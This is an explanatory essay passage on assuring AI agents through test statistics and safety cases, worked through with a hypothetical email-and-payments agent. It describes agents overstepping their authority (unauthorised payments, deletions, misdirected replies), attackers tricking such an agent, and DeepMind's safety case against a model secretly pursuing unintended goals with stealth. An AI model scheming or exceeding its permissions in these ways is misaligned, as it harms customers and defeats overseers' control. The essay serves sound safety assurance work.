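Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who makes a claim about a system's failure probability but isn't certain of it. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100,000. In the worst case, if the engineer is wrong, the system always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be just over 1%, which is about a thousand times the claimed limit and comes almost entirely from the engineer's doubt.

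Test results help because passing even one test rules out a system that always fails. Conservative Bayesian inference combines test results with prior evidence. It requires only one or two prior statements that the assessor can defend, and assumes the worst about everything else. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail.

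For the mail agent, suppose the developer can justify a probability of at least θ that the violation rate is no higher than ε. The target is a higher rate, p. After n independent clean runs, the probability that the true rate is at or below p is at least:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The proof consists of finding the least favourable belief that fits the developer's statement. That statement places probability θ between 0 and ε, and a clean test supports this part of the belief least if all of it lies at ε. The remaining probability lowers confidence most if it lies just above p, where the agent misses the target but has the best chance of passing the test anyway. Bayes' rule then gives the formula.

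The table shows how many clean runs the developer needs for 95% confidence that the rate meets each of two targets. In both cases, the prior belief is that the rate is no more than a tenth of the target.

| Prior confidence, θ | Clean runs for a target of 1 in 1,000 | Clean runs for a target of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No prior (ordinary upper bound) | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 50% | 3,270 | 32,715 |
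| 80% | 1,731 | 17,312 |
| 90% | 830 | 8,302 |

A justified prior of 90% cuts the failure-free testing required by almost three-quarters, which would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to about 76 million. In 2020, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied theorems of this kind to self-driving cars.

A 50% prior belief that the agent meets the target makes the requirement slightly stricter than the ordinary one, because the Bayesian result is the probability that this is true, which the ordinary bound doesn't give. Without such a prior, that probability could be zero after any number of clean runs, since all the belief might lie on failure rates just above the target.

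For a small, fixed program, the assessor may also be able to justify some probability that it has no relevant fault, which means setting ε to zero. Zhao's thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, studies such arguments. It describes some of its results as very conservative and suggests that they could serve as warnings when someone makes a bolder claim on weaker reasoning. Such an argument might work for the permission check, but it is unlikely to work for a language model that reads arbitrary email. If the solver's proof and a code review justify 90% confidence that no forbidden payment can get through, testing 7,472 forbidden requests without a failure would justify 95% confidence that the failure rate on such requests is below 1 in 10,000.

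For the agent, the prior would have to come from earlier versions. If twenty updates all stayed well below the target in real use, that would be some reason to expect the same of the next, provided it is a similar kind of change. Those updates are a fair comparison for a slightly adjusted model with the same tools, but not for a much more capable model with new access. The UK AI Security Institute found experience with older models a poor guide to Mythos 5 for that reason. The developer also can't base the prior on the 3,000 test traces, because that would count the same evidence twice.

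Suppose that before testing, the developer is 90% confident that the new version's violation rate is below 1 in 100,000. The 3,000 clean traces then raise confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 to only 92%. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior, so reviewers should spend more time on the reasons for the 90% than on the test.

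## How a safety case combines test results with other evidence

The developer's 90% confidence in the new version needs reasons that other people can examine. The usual place to set them out is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and industries from carmaking to healthcare now use them.

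### Claims, arguments and defeaters

In a simple example from Koopman (2021), the claim is that a self-driving car avoids pedestrians. The argument is that the car detects them and steers around them, and the evidence is tests, analysis and simulations. Each step of the argument becomes a smaller claim with its own evidence, and another claim covers stopping when the car can't steer around someone.

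Test results are evidence, which supports a claim only through an argument. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, use the older term "warrant" for the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. They distinguish this from assumptions, which a case relies on without arguing for them. For the mail agent, the evidence is 3,000 clean traces, the warrant is the zero-failure formula, and one assumption is that next month's mail will resemble the mail in the sample. A reviewer who doubts that assumption can accept every test result and still reject the claim.

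A defeater is a specific reason to doubt part of a case. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as an audit that finds violations in 1% of live runs. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim. If the mail agent's grader turned out never to flag anything, the violation rate might still be low, but the 3,000 clean verdicts would no longer be evidence that it is. Undercutting defeaters are easy to overlook because nothing has visibly gone wrong.

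### Structural coverage under DO-178C

DO-178C, the aviation software standard, requires developers to base their tests on the software's requirements. For more critical software, they must then identify any code those tests did not run. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, stresses that this second step, structural coverage analysis, is a check on the tests and not a form of testing. A gap may mean the developers missed a test or a requirement, or that the code does something nobody asked for.

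The required coverage rises with the harm a failure could cause. Suppose the mail agent's permission check had to meet these requirements, and its rule allows a payment if the account is approved and the amount is within the limit. Level D requires no coverage analysis. At level C, tests must run every statement in the code at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. One allowed payment and one refused payment would do this for the rule. But the refused payment could be to an unapproved account, so the tests might never try an excessive amount with an approved account, and a faulty limit could go unnoticed.

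Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, closes that gap by requiring tests that show each condition can change the decision on its own. Three payments are enough here: one that meets both conditions, one that fails only the first and one that fails only the second. For a rule that joins ten conditions with "and", 11 tests are enough, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

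Coverage analysis can also expose a forgotten branch in the code, such as one that lets the developer's test accounts skip the limit. No requirement mentions that branch, so tests written from the requirements are unlikely to reach it.

None of this produces a failure rate, and DO-178C doesn't require one. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepts disciplined development where a system is too complex to test exhaustively. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, calls it a conundrum that regulators tolerate fewer failures from more critical functions, while the extra work for those functions is all about correctness. One proposed answer is that this work raises the probability that the program has no dangerous fault.

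The method has a good record, but nobody knows how much of that record is due to the method. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), which examines the previous edition, reports that no loss of a passenger jet had been attributed to software failure, when more than 22,000 were in service. It found no public evidence of the defect rate that level A achieves. Rushby points to other likely causes of the good record, including that the industry changes slowly and investigates every accident.

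DO-178C also takes the software's safety requirements from a separate process and checks only that the software meets them. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 showed how much depends on that process. Flight-control software that was working as specified pushed the nose down repeatedly because of a false sensor reading.

For the mail agent, this approach suits the permission check, which has written requirements and code with branches. It doesn't suit the model, which has no such branches, but the developer can still take the first step and confirm that at least one trace tests each permission. Without this step, a random sample of mail may contain no thread that gives the agent a reason to delete something.

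### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 covers driving systems that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken, for example because the software fails to recognise an unusual vehicle. It divides scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The same division works for the mail agent.

| | Agent stays within its authority | Agent may overstep |
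|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | An invoice from an approved supplier | A supplier's change of bank account |
| Unknown to the developer | An unlisted situation that the agent happens to handle well | A very long thread in which the agent loses track of the payment limit |

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. A group with fewer scenarios can still pose more risk, because one hazardous situation that occurs every day can matter more than a hundred that almost never occur.

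The mail agent's targeted runs with changed bank details are part of the explicit evaluation, and the random traces are part of the statistical testing. Suppose 2,700 of the 3,000 random traces match a kind of situation on the developer's list. The other 300 also contained no violations, so the violation rate in unlisted situations is below about 1.0%. Those situations make up roughly 10% of traffic, so they could still add 0.1% to the overall rate, which equals the original bound. Only more random traces or a longer list will lower that figure.

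The developer also has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and ISO 21448 gives limited help with that. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) treats how the standard specifies these acceptance criteria as one of the main problems, since the criteria determine the test targets. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but does not give the number of hazardous scenarios or their probabilities.

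ISO 21448 requires monitoring after release. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this includes checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. A developer who had estimated the mail agent's violation rate from replay would have to compare that estimate with the rate in use.

### Monitoring after release under UL 4600

UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, ties such monitoring to individual claims. According to the standards body UL, it requires a safety case that covers essentially everything needed for safety, including whatever supports the vehicle. It sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, so a company can't comply just by driving a certain number of miles.

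Companies must choose safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim in the case still holds. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that a company has to act when an indicator crosses its limit. Lagging indicators, such as a count of unauthorised payments, change only after harm has occurred. Leading indicators give earlier warning, and one for the mail agent would be the number of payments the permission check refuses. If refusals tripled after an update, the model would be requesting far more payments it shouldn't, even though no money had gone missing.

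The developer can also use an indicator to test an assumption. For example, the share of mail from each trade shows whether current traffic still looks like the sample, and measuring it doesn't require a grader.

### The Nimrod Review and confirmation bias

A safety case can appear complete and still miss a serious hazard. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that a careful one would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

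In passages quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This assumption led the people writing the safety case to treat it as a box-ticking exercise. The mail agent's developer could easily make the same mistake with 3,000 clean traces, which represent much less operating history.

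Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks careless work is only part of the problem. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises her objection that confirmation bias leads people who set out to argue that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult to produce, and may be impossible.

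Defenders of safety cases accept part of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say some criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they find the risk of confirmation bias credible. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why the engineers who check aircraft for the FAA don't suffer from it just as badly. It's a good question, because many of those engineers work for the companies they check. This suggests that the bias isn't limited to safety cases, but it could still do harm in both settings.

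Independent review may not prevent a poor safety case. The Nimrod's case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. A reviewer who shares the authors' assumptions, or who only checks that the documents are in order, may add little. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases improved rather than abolished. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to writing safety cases, according to a December 2009 statement.

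*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) addresses the bias more directly. It requires safety case writers to search for defeaters, and to write counterclaims and whole counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. For the mail agent, a counter-case would start with other possible explanations for the 3,000 clean verdicts. The grader might be broken. The test might have played back the old model's responses, or discarded every run that departed from its recording. The team might have tuned the agent on the same traces. The developer can investigate each of these in a day or two, but probably wouldn't have thought to after a perfect score without a counter-case.

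*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows how to handle a defeater once somebody finds one. In its example, a safety case claims that monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within a day, and the defeater casts doubt on the evidence for that claim. The people writing the case can refute the defeater, change the system so that it no longer applies, or record it as a residual doubt that somebody has to accept before release. Assurance 2.0 doesn't specify how much doubt is too much, so a determined company could still release the system, but its doubts would be on record.

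### Safety cases for AI models

In 2024, two papers proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models. Clymer and colleagues defined a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting, and focused on catastrophes costing billions of dollars or thousands of lives. Buhl and colleagues considered a broader range of hazards and said it was still largely unclear what such a case would look like. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added safety cases to their safety policies, and UK AISI has published sketches and templates.

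Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that most of this work justifies a release on the grounds that final tests found nothing dangerous. Engineers trust an aircraft engine because of decisions they made throughout its design, and firing birds at it is only one step. The paper's outline therefore asks for controls on each hazard during development, at release and afterwards. The criticism of relying on passed tests is fair, but a company that rents its model can do only part of what they ask, because it didn't choose the training data and may know little about who did or why.

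In one of the most explicit safety cases published so far, DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. To do so, it says, a model would need both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and the stealth of a top human expert. DeepMind uses Gemini's performance on test tasks as evidence that it lacks at least one of these abilities. If both are necessary, lacking either is enough to rule out this kind of harm.

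*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little involvement from DeepMind. They praised its clarity but couldn't establish several basic facts about what it covered:

- DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own thresholds, such as losses above $1 billion.
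- It was unclear whether the claim applied to the model alone or also to the model with tools and long-term memory.
- "Internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.
- The case had no account of what behaviour would make it invalid, although developers actively work to improve some of the abilities it says the model lacks.

The reviewers also gave counterexamples to the first step of the argument. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither involved stealth. Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, and both events were accidents, which DeepMind may not have meant to cover. But the CrowdStrike crash shows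 that one bad change can get through ordinary oversight and cause enormous damage, so a model with access to the same kind of system might not need to be highly skilled at deception to do similar harm.

No result on the test tasks could have answered that objection, because the objection is about whether the tested abilities are the ones that matter. The mail agent's developer has the same problem if the traces measure payments but the damage comes from what the agent writes in its replies.

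Safety cases also apply to AI systems other than frontier models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies its templates to a government system that evaluates tenders. It links the case's claims to live measurements so that people can recheck the claims as the system changes. Keeping such cases up to date at scale is still difficult. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that nobody can approve an agent once and for all, so a case without live measurements would soon be out of date.

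### A safety case for the mail agent

The top claim has to specify the version, the users and the period. Suppose the claim is that the new version of the mail agent, with its current tools, is safe enough for the company's current customers for the next 30 days. The developer defines "safe enough" as fewer than 1 violation in 500 ordinary runs, with firm limits on payments. At 10,000 runs a day, that means fewer than 20 violations a day. Twenty wrongly archived emails might be tolerable, but 20 payments to thieves would not be, so the case needs different evidence for different kinds of harm.

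| Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 500 ordinary runs contains a violation | 3,000 random traces that nobody used for tuning, and a grader tested on planted violations | Six or more violations in 1,000 audited live runs |
| No payment goes to an unapproved account or takes a customer above $5,000 a day | A solver's analysis of the permission check, forbidden requests sent straight to it, and attempts to go around it | One such payment, or any route to the bank that avoids the check |
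| Skilled attackers can't readily make the agent leak mail or trick an owner into approving an account | Two weeks of adaptive red-teaming against this version | One attack that works repeatedly |
| Owners can recover mail the agent wrongly archives or deletes | Recovery tests, and a permission check that refuses permanent deletion | One email that nobody can recover |
| Live use still resembles the tests | Daily monitoring of the model version, the tools and the customer mix | A new model or tool, or too much mail from a type of customer the sample barely covers |

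The 3,000 traces are the main evidence for only the first claim. They don't support a bound of 1 in 1,000, because the grader misses some violations. If it catches 70 of 100 planted violations, it probably catches more than 60% of similar ones, and the upper bound becomes about 1 in 600, which is only slightly below the claimed 1 in 500. If a reviewer then found that so many traces were similar that the effective sample was half as large, the bound would rise to about 1 in 300 and the claim would fail, even though no one had seen a violation.

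Live audits can rebut the claim, but slowly. Suppose people read 1,000 random runs a week, miss no violations, and raise an alarm if they find six or more. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 500, they would raise a false alarm in less than 2% of weeks. If the rate were twice that, they would still find fewer than six in nearly four weeks out of five. The developer should therefore also add up the results across weeks.

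The payment claim doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so a single counterexample defeats it. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a permission check that could strengthen the claim. The check tracks where security-sensitive details came from and issues permissions that expire and carry a budget. In the mail agent, it could refuse to add an account number that appears only in an incoming email.

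How strongly red-teaming supports the third claim depends on how capable the red team was, so the safety case shouldn't rely on it to protect customers' money. If an attacker tricks an owner into approving an account, the daily limit caps the loss at $5,000 per customer per day. A reviewer writing a counter-case might point out that the same trick could fool the owners of 1,000 businesses at once, for a total loss of $5 million in a day. The developer could then add a second limit, across all customers, on payments to any newly approved account.

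Another defeater, which is harder to remove, is that some of the 20 violations a day could be confidential replies sent to the wrong person. Unlike archiving an email, sending such a reply can't be undone. Holding every reply to a new recipient until the owner approves it would reduce the risk but make the agent more annoying to use. Otherwise, the developer has to record the risk as a residual doubt, and a named person at the company has to accept it.

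The last claim could fail first. Suppose again that 300 of the traces came from builders and the rest from shops. Those 300 traces are consistent with a violation rate as high as about 1.0% among builders, or 1.7% after allowing for violations the grader misses. Builders sent 10% of the mail in the sample. If their share rises above about 12%, the traces no longer support an overall rate below 1 in 500. A modest advertising campaign aimed at builders could cause that within the 30 days. The developer would then have to replay and grade a larger sample of builders' mail, or keep new builders from using the agent until that is done.
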